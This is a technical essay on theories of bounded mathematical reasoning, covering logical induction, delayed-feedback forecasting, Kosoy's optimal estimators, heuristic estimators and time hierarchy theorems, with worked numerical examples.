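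The theorem is that the output tends to p on every irreducible pattern, but it gives no rate, even though the definition of such a pattern includes one. For large N, the proof bounds the error by a constant times √(log log Q)/√Q, but Q may grow extremely slowly. In the Benford sequence, the only first digits anyone can compute are those of 27 and 3²⁷. Neither is a 1, so the observed frequency of 1s is 0 out of 2.

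### When the answers come late

The more general difficulty is that a reasoner has to make many similar predictions long before it learns the answers to hard questions. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies this problem with random outcomes, for which the correct probabilities are known. In its main example, a forecaster predicts the result of one fair coin toss once, a second toss ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on, and learns each result only after making all the predictions about it.

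The best forecast is always 1/2, which incurs a squared error of 1/4 per prediction. After four coins, or 1,111 predictions, the total loss is 277.75. If the fourth coin lands heads, a gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has lost at most 111, even if the first three coins all landed tails. The optimal forecaster is behind by at least 166.75, which is 15% of the number of predictions. If the fourth coin lands tails, a gambler who always predicts tails is ahead by at least as much.

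The same thing happens with every later coin, because each one accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far. Regret is the difference between a forecaster's loss and that of the best rival in hindsight. Here no forecaster's average regret tends to zero, not even the optimal one's. To avoid high regret against both gamblers, a forecaster would have to lean towards the correct side of every coin, and with fair coins it will fail infinitely often.

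Each gambler has an expected loss of 1/2 per prediction, twice that of the constant forecast. Regret is high only because it is measured against whichever gambler has been luckier. Kosoy's inequality fixes the competitor first and then averages over the questions, so the constant forecast would need no error allowance against either gambler. A reasoner about mathematics cannot repeat history in this way, since π has only one sequence of digits.

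Giving later predictions less weight solves the problem for this example. If prediction n counts for 1/(10n), every coin has roughly the same total weight. But the gamblers succeed again if the k-th coin repeats 10^(10^k) times, and no single set of weights works for every pattern of delays.

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an algorithm called EvOp, which instead ignores most of the predictions. It has a list of forecasters and works as follows:

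1. For each pair of forecasters, it finds a prediction on which they clearly disagree. It then skips all their further disagreements until the answer to this one arrives, and only then looks for the next.
2. It adds up the difference between their losses on the selected predictions, with a small bonus for the forecaster under examination, so that a rival has more to prove the longer the comparison lasts.
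3. It scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival, with adjustments for their places in the list, and copies the forecaster with the best score.

A gambler can now win or lose only once per coin. If a forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities on some subsequence, its score there stays within a fixed bound with probability 1, while the score of any forecaster that keeps disagreeing with it by some fixed amount gets worse without limit. EvOp's loss on that subsequence therefore converges to the optimal forecaster's. If no forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities, EvOp is not guaranteed to find the best one available, whereas Kosoy's sampling estimator competes with the best short program even if that program is not close to the truth.

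EvOp also learns very slowly. In the coin example it gets at most one comparison per coin, so 20 comparisons take about 10¹⁹ predictions. In general, the bound on the time it needs comes from iterating the delay function once per comparison. Garrabrant and colleagues write that to call their bounds weak "is an understatement". If some computations never finish, there is no bound.

### A market in sentences

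EvOp and the Benford algorithm cover only special kinds of sequences, and neither is guaranteed to give related sentences compatible probabilities. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed a single criterion, based on a stock market, that overcomes both limitations.

Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, and the price of a share is the reasoner's current probability for the sentence. A slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it could have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

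A trader is a program that places orders each day. It is efficient if its running time on day n is polynomial in n. The size of its orders may depend on the prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Before all the sentences have been settled, a trader's holdings have one possible value for each assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, over all days and all such assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If "φ or ψ"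 is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. The criterion allows any finite profit, however large, and the limit can differ from trader to trader. Kosoy's definition similarly gives each competitor its own slack function.

### How to set the prices

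Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They first showed how to protect a market from a single trader. Let T(p) be the number of shares of a sentence that the trader orders at price p, negative if it sells. An adjustment rule replaces p with p + T(p), limited to the range from 0 to 1. For example, suppose the trader orders 0.6 − p shares. At a price of 0.4 it buys 0.2 shares, so the rule raises the price to 0.6, where the trader orders nothing.

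With many sentences, the trader's orders depend continuously on all the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At these prices the trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot profit whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm can only approximate these prices with fractions, which lets the trader gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, or at most $1 in total.

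Continuity also solves a problem with sentences about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would be stable. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must order nothing at some price in between. Kosoy's reflective estimators solve the same problem with randomly drawn advice.

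The algorithm next combines all efficient traders into one. For each trader and each whole number b, it creates a copy that scales down the trader's orders so that the copy can never lose more than b dollars. The copy of trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and traders join the combination one by one as the days pass. Together, the copies can lose at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, the combination could too, but the algorithm sets prices that limit the combination's profit to $1.

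This argument actually gives an explicit limit on each copy's profit. A copy that gained G dollars would leave the combination with at least 2^(−k−b)·G − 2, and this cannot exceed 1, so

$$G \le 3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

For trader number 1,000 with a budget of $1, the limit is about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars. Weights that shrink more slowly would lower it. So this algorithm, unlike the criterion, limits the total amount each trader can take from it, but not how long the trader needs to do so.

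The running time is also enormous. To find prices, the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences the traders buy or sell. With 100 sentences there can be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state an overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

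### What the market learns, and when

If an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the n-th theorem on day n tends to $1, even if the theorem's proof does not appear until long after day n. If the price were below 1 − ε infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect a profit of at least ε, so its profits would grow without limit.

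A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can select a subsequence in which the frequency of truth differs from p. The prices of such sentences also tend to p. So if far-off digits of π are hard to predict in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. This definition is looser than that of an irreducible pattern because it requires only that the frequencies converge to p, without limiting the deviation among the first m sentences.

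Garrabrant and colleagues say that the market learns such patterns "in a timely manner", meaning that for every ε there is a day N after which the n-th price on day n is always within ε of its target. They add that N may be arbitrarily large.

For example, suppose that the proof of the n-th theorem appears on day 2ⁿ, and that the trader described above can afford one share at a time. It buys a share on day 1 and buys another each time one pays out, so its next purchases are on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The last of these does not pay out until day 2^65,536. If the trader gains 10 cents on each share, it has earned 40 cents by day 65,536, although the prices may have been wrong every day. A better trader could earn more quickly, but the criterion sets no deadline for the prices to improve.

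Late answers also weaken the guarantees on the market's average error. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where all the sentences in a block have the same truth value, like the repeated coins. If nobody can predict these values, the right price is 50 cents, but the share of true sentences so far keeps swinging up and down forever. On such a sequence, a logical inductor's average bias comes close to zero infinitely often but need not stay there. The average bias does tend to zero on any suitably selected subsequence in which an efficient program can settle each sentence before the market prices the next.

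They also prove that no program can bound how long convergence takes for every theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and any ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ, and the other looks for an ε and a day after the calculated one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. One of them must succeed, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence tends to a limit below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems in a theory that can describe computations.

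The argument requires only that prices tend to 1 for theorems and to something lower for unprovable sentences, so every computable reasoner with these two properties has the same limitation. But the result concerns a single formula for all sentences, so it doesn't rule out a known rate for a particular sequence of theorems or for theorems whose proofs have a known maximum length.

### Promises and tests

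Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply similar ideas to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses from a list of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

1. Its average overestimate, which is the sum of its estimates minus the sum of its rewards, divided by the number of rounds, must not stay above zero in the limit.
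2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the choice in round t is between a sure payment of x and the value (0 or 1) of the 2^t-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must then actually earn about as much as the larger of x and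 1/2, so it has to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure payment when x is above.

The first condition sets no rate of convergence, and it constrains only an average, so the agent may be badly wrong in rare rounds. For example, an agent that overestimates by 1 in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on can still satisfy it. Kosoy's averaged tolerance similarly allows an estimator to fail when its budget is one of these numbers.

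To construct such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Hypotheses bid for the right to make the decision, and no hypothesis can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays what it promised and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even one that has lost everything will eventually get another test. The agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the total of the allowances. In their example, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets their conditions, and the two show how the speed of learning depends on details that the criterion leaves open:

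| Allowance in round n | Rounds until hypothesis 10 has received 1/2 | Limit on the average overestimate after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n·i²) | about 3 × 10²¹ | 0.00002 |
| 1/(√n·i²) | about 660 | 0.003 |

With a larger allowance, the agent tests good hypotheses sooner, but it also accepts more promises that turn out to be false. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If they take on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, this factor is necessary.

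Oesterheld and colleagues, too, reject regret as a standard. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, and the other would pay 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. The agent learns to take the 1/2, although in every round the other option would have paid twice as much. Any deterministic agent has a long-run average regret of at least 1/4 here. An agent could reduce its regret by choosing at random, but they find it implausible that rationality should require this. They also show that minimising regret can mean earning less.

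### Exact identities instead of limits

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have tried to state conditions that hold at every stage of reasoning. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider an algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and outputs an estimate G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, G only works out what follows from the arguments it receives and doesn't look for others.

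For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. A reasoner with no information about the digits should count each as 4.5, so its estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should change the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should change it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is 78, the true value of Y.

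Before seeing any of these proofs, G should not expect them to move its estimate in a particular direction, since otherwise it could have moved already. This gives a condition called iterated estimation. For every set of arguments Π and every smaller set Π′ contained in it,

$$G\big(G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big) = G(Y\mid\Pi').$$

A second condition, error orthogonality, requires that G's other estimates should not help to predict its error. For any expression X and any subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

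$$G\big((Y-G(Y\mid\Pi))\cdot G(X\mid\Pi_1)\mid\Pi_2\big) = 0.$$

If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve it.

Logical inductors have a property much like the first condition. The price they assign to the n-th sentence on day n differs from their day-n expectation of its price on some later day by an amount that tends to zero. Christiano and colleagues require exact equality. But G could satisfy iterated estimation trivially by treating every expression of the form G(Y | Π) as a special case, even if its estimates were bad. G is also likely to be a complicated algorithm, which makes its estimates of its own outputs hard to analyse.

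They therefore also study a condition that refers to the true values. Given a distribution over expressions Y and a quantity X that might help to predict them, an estimator f is X-accurate if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

With X = 1, this means only that the errors average to zero. With more predictors, accuracy can become infeasible. For the expected product of several jointly normal random variables, computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula), even for a small and simple set of predictors. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no accurate estimator, linear or not, is feasible for this problem. If the errors only have to be approximately uncorrelated with the predictors, an efficient method exists under certain assumptions about the predictors, but the general case is open. For their other example,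 the permanent of a matrix, linear regression on three predictors gives an accurate estimator, but they found obstacles there too.

### Is a limit worth having?

*Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. The market could price every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 2", at 50 cents for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and still satisfy the criterion. Nobody could therefore tell from a reasoner's behaviour over any finite period whether it meets the criterion, which is a clear argument against judging reasoners only in the limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises a related practical objection, that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The theory also sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

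Oesterheld and colleagues reply that nobody can do much better. They consider a theory of how best to use ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, or of the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and write that "such a theory cannot exist". There is good reason to agree for a single question, because a program that simply prints the right answer beats every method of reasoning, as the licence plate illustrated. A standard for reasoners therefore has to cover many questions.

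The standard may still be able to include a rate. Kosoy's definition also covers many questions, and it can require the slack to be negligible or polynomially small, though an optimal estimator may then not exist. The theorem about uncomputable convergence rules out only a single bound for all sentences. Even these theories allow explicit figures, such as the limits on a trader's profit and on an agent's overestimates, though the figures may be useless in practice.

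Garrabrant and colleagues defend logical induction differently, by comparing their algorithm, which they admit has "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds", to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's method considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. No computer can run it, but statistics and machine learning often use its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that their market will similarly lead to practical methods, and that designers of AI systems will find it easier to build reliable approximations to an algorithm with known good behaviour.

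This is a good defence of the algorithm as a source of ideas, but a weaker one of the criterion as a test of whether a reasoner is ideal. An engineer who builds a fast approximation needs to know how much accuracy it loses, but the criterion does not penalize errors on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between a logical inductor's running time and how fast its prices converge, but they leave open how to quantify it.

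## Problems that have no optimal estimator

A problem can lack an optimal estimator for two reasons. First, extra computing time may keep improving the estimates, so that for every polynomial-time estimator, some slower one is better by more than the tolerance allows. A looser tolerance can remove this obstacle, because the gains may then count as negligible. Second, the right answer may depend on the problem size in a way that no efficient program can compute. Loosening the tolerance doesn't help in this case, but giving the estimator a little advice, meaning extra information that depends only on the problem size, does.

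### Endless improvement

Suppose hard questions come in types 1, 2, 3 and so on. A hard question of size k consists of its type i and a random string of k bits. A single program can answer questions of every type i in k^i steps, but no noticeably faster program can distinguish the answers from coin tosses. The answer to every other question is no.

An estimator that runs for k² steps can answer types 1 and 2. On higher types, its best output is 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4. An estimator that runs for k³ steps also answers type 3, so its mean squared error is lower by a quarter of the probability of type 3.

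The same holds for every exponent. Any polynomial-time estimator P runs within k^d steps for some d. A competitor that answers type d + 1 correctly and copies P on everything else beats P by about a quarter of that type's probability. Whether P can still be optimal depends on how fast this probability shrinks as k grows.

| Probability of type i | Gain from k³ steps over k² at k = 1,000 | Same gain at k = 1,000,000 | Slack that permits an optimal estimator |
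|---|---|---|---|
| $k^{-i}$ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Polynomially small or looser |
| $(\log k)^{-i}$ | 0.00025 | 0.00003 | Merely vanishing |
| $2^{-i}$ | 0.031 | 0.031 | Vanishing on average over budgets |

If type i has probability k^(−i), the gain from one more power of k is k^(−d−1)/4. Multiplying this by k^(d+2) gives k/4, which grows without limit, so the gain is not negligible and no estimator is optimal with negligible slack. With slack M/k, an estimator that reports 1/2 on every hard question is optimal, because hard questions of all types together make up only about 1/k of the total. With slack M/k³, an estimator needs to answer only types 1 and 2. If the user sets an accuracy parameter a, the estimator can answer every type with k^i ≤ a, which takes at most about a steps, and the remaining types have a total probability of at most 2/a.

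With probabilities of (log k)^(−i), hard questions make up about 1/log k of the total, a share that tends to zero. Reporting 1/2 on all of them is therefore optimal if the slack only has to tend to zero. But for every M, the gain from each further power of k eventually exceeds M/k, so no estimator is optimal with polynomially small slack, whether the rate is fixed or the user sets it. In both examples, an estimator that never answers a hard question becomes optimal once the tolerance is loose enough.

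With probabilities of 2^(−i), the gain does not shrink as k grows, so no estimator is optimal under any tolerance that requires the slack to vanish at every size. Adding a budget parameter t does not by itself make an optimal estimator possible. At t = k⁵, for example, a polynomial-time estimator still runs for only some fixed power of k, and a competitor that uses a higher power gains a fixed amount.

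Averaging over budgets helps. An estimator with budget t can answer every type with k^i ≤ t and report 1/2 on the others. Its error is 1/4 until t reaches k, then 1/8 at k, 1/16 at k², 1/64 at k⁴ and 1/1,024 at k⁸. Raising the budget from 2 to k takes log log k squarings, which the averaged tolerance permits, and the later errors fall so fast that they add only a constant to the sum. The estimator's whole error, not just its slack, is therefore within the tolerance, so it counts as perfect. Under the averaged tolerance no uncertainty remains about these questions, although any one polynomial-time program leaves a fixed share of them unanswered.

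### The theorems behind the example

The example assumes that problems of every difficulty exist. Time hierarchy theorems prove this, but only some are strong enough for the example. In the original theorem of 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns assigned a fast program to each input x. A slower program simulates that fast program on x and outputs the opposite answer, so every fast program is wrong on at least one input. But those inputs may be rare, and an estimator doesn't have to be right on rare inputs.

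A proof that most inputs require a long running time may not be enough either. *On Average Time Hierarchies* (Goldmann, Grape and Hastad, 1997) constructs a problem on which every correct program must run for nearly T steps on almost all inputs. An input consists of a short string x and a longer string y. The answer is yes if no program of at most log |x| bits can print x from y within T steps, where |x| is the length of x. If a correct program were fast on more than a few of the strings x, a short program could run it on every x, find one with the answer yes and print it, which would make the correct answer no. But almost all the answers are yes, and a correct program needs the long running time only to rule out the rare exceptions. If x has 10 bits, there are 1,024 possible strings and only 15 programs of at most 3 bits, so a program that always outputs yes is right at least 98.5% of the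 time.

The example needs problems on which faster programs do little better than random guessing. In *On Heuristic Time Hierarchies*, Pervyshev reports a theorem that Wilber proved in 1983. For any 1 ≤ c < d and any a, some problem is solvable in n^d steps, but every deterministic program that runs for n^c steps correctly answers a fraction between 1/2 − 1/n^a and 1/2 + 1/n^a of the inputs of each length n. The example uses such problems as its types.

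*Time Hierarchies* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2007) states a version, based on work by Goldreich and Wigderson, that also holds against advice. For some constant C and every i, there is a problem that a deterministic program solves in n^(Ci) steps, but every program that runs for n^i steps with i log n bits of advice answers correctly on less than a fraction 1/2 + 1/n^i of the inputs of each sufficiently large length n. The types are further apart in difficulty than in the idealised example, but the argument is the same, so improvement continues even with logarithmic advice. An estimator outputs a number rather than a yes or no, but comparing the number with a suitable threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, and the threshold fits in the advice.

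If estimators may use advice of polynomial length, a counting argument can replace the hierarchy theorem. Let a question of type i be one of k^i numbers, and let a separate coin toss determine the answer to each. Advice of k^i bits can store all the answers for type i, but k² bits can hold little information about a table of k³ answers. At k = 1,000, the advice has a million bits to describe a billion coin tosses, and even the best description lets an estimator predict only about 52% of them. An estimator's own coin tosses do not help it guess the table, so the argument also covers randomized estimators.

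### Randomized algorithms

The theory has gaps for randomized algorithms without advice. A randomized program solves a yes-or-no problem only if it gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. A program may output yes exactly half the time on some inputs. A second program that simulates the first and reverses its answers then also outputs yes half the time on those inputs, so the second program may not solve any problem. No procedure can list exactly the programs that avoid this.

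Itsykson, Knop and Sokolov report in *Heuristic time hierarchies via hierarchies for sampling distributions* that the best known result for ordinary randomized time separates n^(log n) steps from 2^(n^ε) steps. They could not prove that more problems can be solved in n^(100 log n) steps than in n steps. In *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* (2021), Lu, Oliveira and Santhanam still counted a hierarchy for randomized time among the major open problems.

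A very small amount of advice avoids the difficulty. Boaz Barak's method, as Fortnow and Santhanam explain it, starts with a problem that has an optimal algorithm, meaning one that is at most polynomially slower than any other. If the optimal algorithm takes T steps, the problem can be solved in T steps but not in some fixed root of T. So an optimal algorithm for one problem helps show that other problems need ever more time. Barak's slower program used about log log n bits of advice, but van Melkebeek and Pervyshev (2007) needed only one. For any 1 ≤ c < d and any number a, they found a problem solvable in n^d steps with one bit of advice but not in n^c steps with a bits.

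*Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* outlines why even this bit is unnecessary for estimators. If the slower program's advice bit is fixed at either 0 or 1, the program's average output on each input is a definite number, even on inputs where it outputs yes half the time. If fast estimators could approximate both averages on every input, a fast program could use one bit of advice to pick the right estimator and solve the hard problem. So at least one of the two averages is too hard for every fast estimator. A slower program can still estimate it without advice, by running many times and averaging the results.

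This shows only that every fast estimator fails on some inputs. But Kosoy's definition allows any distribution over questions, including one that gives probability 2^(−j) to an input on which the j-th fast estimator fails. At infinitely many sizes, that estimator then has an error that does not shrink with k. This extends the negative results in the table to randomized estimators without advice.

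Such a distribution is contrived, but Pervyshev proved a hierarchy theorem for uniformly random inputs. For any constants a and c, there is a problem that some polynomial-time randomized algorithm solves on all but a 1/n^a fraction of the inputs of each length n, but that no algorithm running for n^c steps solves on a 1/2 + 1/n^a fraction of the inputs at every length.

To defeat a faster program F, Pervyshev's slower program S uses a long range of input lengths:

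1. At the top of the range, S has enough time to work out F's most common answer at the bottom of the range. It gives the opposite answer to every input.
2. At every other length, S samples F's answers at the next length up and repeats the most common one.

If F agreed with S on clearly more than half of the inputs at every length, the opposite of F's most common answer at the bottom length would pass down from one length to the next until it became F's most common answer at the bottom, a contradiction. The top length is exponential in a power of the bottom length, so the lengths at which F fails may be extremely far apart. These failures still count, because an optimal estimator has to keep its slack within the tolerance at all sizes.

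Itsykson and colleagues found a simpler proof. They also showed that if one-way functions exist, a deterministic polynomial-time program can solve the hard problem on every input. For any fixed polynomial time limit, randomized algorithms that are allowed more time can solve more problems if one-way functions exist, or if randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Of Impagliazzo's five worlds, only Heuristica and Pessiland satisfy neither condition, so whether more time helps in this way remains open only for those two.

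### A quasi-optimal predictor

Kosoy found a more natural problem with endless improvement while working on the earliest version of the theory, which used circuits instead of programs. Consider a yes-or-no problem f and a family of polynomial-size circuits P_k with outputs between 0 and 1. The family is a quasi-optimal predictor if, for every other such family Q_k, some function δ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P_k-f)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_k-f)^2\big] + \delta(k), \qquad \delta(k)\to 0.$$

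It is an optimal predictor if δ can always be negligible.

In the example, a predictor has to guess the hidden bit x·r from f(x) and r, where f is now a one-to-one one-way function that resists polynomial-size circuits. At size k, the length of x is a random number below k. Kosoy proves that the constant predictor 1/2 is quasi-optimal for this problem, and states that no optimal predictor exists.

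The reason is that some questions are very short. Suppose trying every possible x is the only way to find the bit. With about k^c trials, a predictor can handle every x of up to c log k bits, which is a fraction of about (c log k)/k of the questions. At k = 1,000, a million trials cover lengths up to about 20, or 2% of the questions, and lower the error by 0.005. A billion trials cover lengths up to about 30 and lower it by 0.0075. Each time the number of trials is multiplied by k, the error falls by about another (log k)/(4k), which tends to zero but is not negligible.

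This gain exceeds M/k once k is large enough, so a slack of M/k is also too strict here. A slack of M/√k would be enough, because strings x of fewer than √k bits make up only 1/√k of the questions, and any polynomial-size circuit gains only a negligible amount on the longer ones. Loosening the polynomial rate, rather than dropping it, would therefore have handled this example. Kosoy instead required only that the slack vanish, however slowly, and hoped that quasi-optimal predictors would exist throughout a broad class of problems that includes this one.

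### When the answer depends only on the size

Now suppose that all questions of size k have the same answer. For example, each question could be the number k followed by random bits, and the answer could be yes if the k-th computer program eventually halts. Consider two simple competitors, one that always reports 1 and one that always reports 0. At every size, one of them makes no error. For an optimal uniform estimator P, the error may exceed each competitor's by only a vanishing amount, so P must be almost exactly right at every large size. P would then solve the halting problem, so no such P exists.

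Reporting 1/2 does not solve the problem for P. In the repeated coin tosses, the constant forecast did well on average against both gamblers because neither knew how the coins would fall. Here, the average at each size is taken over questions that all have the same answer, and one of the two competitors always gives that answer. This is an example of what MIRI described as incomparable estimators that no single estimator can improve on all at once.

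Kosoy generalises the argument using advice. A perfect estimator exists for every problem of this kind if a constant amount of advice is available and only finitely many answers occur, all of them rational numbers (Proposition 5.7). The advice at size k is the answer, and the estimator prints it. If the answer can be any real number within fixed bounds, the advice contains an approximation. An accuracy of ζ takes about log(1/ζ) bits and leaves a squared error of at most ζ², so for answers between 0 and 1, about ten bits bring the squared error below one in a million. Questions of different sizes must be different strings, since otherwise the same question could have two answers.

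A uniform optimal estimator must also match competitors that use a constant amount of advice, even though the definition compares it only with uniform ones. Let Q be a competitor whose advice never exceeds l bits. For each of the possible strings a, let Q_a be the program that always uses a as its advice, whatever the size. Each Q_a is uniform, so P beats it or falls short by at most some slack ε_a within the tolerance. At any particular size, Q behaves exactly like one of the programs Q_a. Therefore

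$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-f)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q-f)^2\big] + \sum_{|a|\le l}\varepsilon_a .$$

The sum has 2^(l+1) − 1 terms. For one bit of advice, the three terms are the slacks against the programs for the empty string, 0 and 1. A finite sum of functions within the tolerance is also within the tolerance, so P is optimal against Q as well.

Q can be the perfect estimator that reads the answer from its advice. Q's error is then zero, and P's error must be within the tolerance of it, so P is perfect too. If a problem of this kind has no uniform perfect estimator, it therefore has no uniform optimal estimator either. The proof requires only that the sum of two permitted slack functions is also permitted. This is true in every fall space, so no choice of tolerance can make an optimal estimator exist here. The argument fails for logarithmic advice, because the number of possible advice strings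 then grows with k and the sum no longer has a fixed number of terms. This is consistent with the general existence theorem for logarithmic advice.

### Turning an estimator into an algorithm

A uniform perfect estimator can exist even if the answer is hard to compute from k, because the question may contain the answer. If every question of size k ended in a 1 when the answer is yes and in a 0 when it is no, an estimator could read the answer from the last digit. Nobody could produce such questions without already knowing the answers.

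Proposition 5.8 excludes this by assuming that an efficient program can generate the questions. An algorithm that receives only the size can then generate a question, run the optimal estimator on it and output yes if the estimate is above 1/2. Because the estimate is rounded, the probability of a wrong answer is at most four times the mean squared error, plus a small term for errors in the generated questions. This probability is within the tolerance because the estimator is perfect.

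With the averaged tolerance, the algorithm also needs a budget, and an estimator may be wrong at any particular one. Proposition 5.9 deals with this by choosing the budget at random. The averaged tolerance limits the weighted sum of the error probabilities to M log log p(k), for some constant M and polynomial p. The algorithm draws t with probability proportional to 1/(t log t) from the budgets below

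$$q(k) = 2^{\lceil\log p(k)\rceil^m}.$$

These budgets have a total weight of at least about (ln 2)²·m·log log p(k), so the average error is at most about M/((ln 2)²m). If m is at least 6M/(ln 2)², the average error is at most 1/6. Drawing the budget with fair coin tosses is only approximately accurate and adds at most another 1/6. The result is a randomized algorithm that answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 and runs in quasi-polynomial time. (The estimator's advice, if it has any, must not depend on the budget.)

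The algorithm is only of theoretical interest. For M = 1, m has to be 13, and with p(k) = k, the largest budget at k = 1,000 would be 2^(10¹³).

A problem whose answer depends only on one number k is essentially a unary language, a set of strings that contain only 1s. The proposition implies that if no randomized algorithm can decide a unary language in quasi-polynomial time, then the matching estimation problem has no uniform optimal estimator under the averaged tolerance. If there is no maximum budget, the converse also holds, so a randomized quasi-polynomial algorithm guarantees a uniform optimal estimator. This is because anything computable in quasi-polynomial time counts as certain under this tolerance, and the estimator only has to repeat the algorithm more times as its budget grows.

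This doesn't contradict the theorem that samplable problems have uniform optimal estimators. A problem is samplable only if a program can generate its questions together with their answers, and such a program would reveal the answer for each k. Proposition 5.9 only requires a program that generates the questions.

Non-existence also spreads from these artificial problems to others. Kosoy defines a kind of reduction that turns an optimal estimator for one problem into an optimal estimator for another. If a unary problem without an optimal estimator reduces to some other problem, then that problem has none either. (As stated, the theorems apply to a slightly stronger form of optimality. Kosoy says that more specialised reductions would remove this restriction but omits the details.)

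### A new division of Impagliazzo's worlds

The most important case is SampNP, the class of NP problems whose questions an efficient program can generate, though not necessarily with their answers. Kosoy constructs a complete problem for this class, meaning one to which all the others reduce. Under the averaged tolerance, this problem has an optimal estimator that uses logarithmic advice, but it has no uniform optimal estimator if NP contains a unary language that randomized algorithms cannot decide in quasi-polynomial time.

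That assumption can be restated in terms of exponential time. The number k has about log k binary digits, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in k takes time exponential in the length of k's binary form. *On Bounded Advice Classes* (2024) uses this correspondence for several pairs of complexity classes. For example, quantum computers can solve some unary language in polynomial time that randomized computers cannot if and only if the two kinds of computer differ in what they can solve in exponential time. Translated the same way, Kosoy's assumption is that some problem has solutions that can be checked in exponential time, but no randomized algorithm solves it in exponential time. This would imply that randomized algorithms cannot solve all of NP in polynomial time, so it is at least as hard to prove as that claim. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not refute it, because they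 are much slower than quasi-polynomial.

Kosoy leaves open whether the complete problem has an optimal estimator that uses some advice but less than a logarithmic amount, such as a constant amount. The argument against uniform estimators does not settle this, because one bit of advice at each size would be enough to store the answer for a single unary language.

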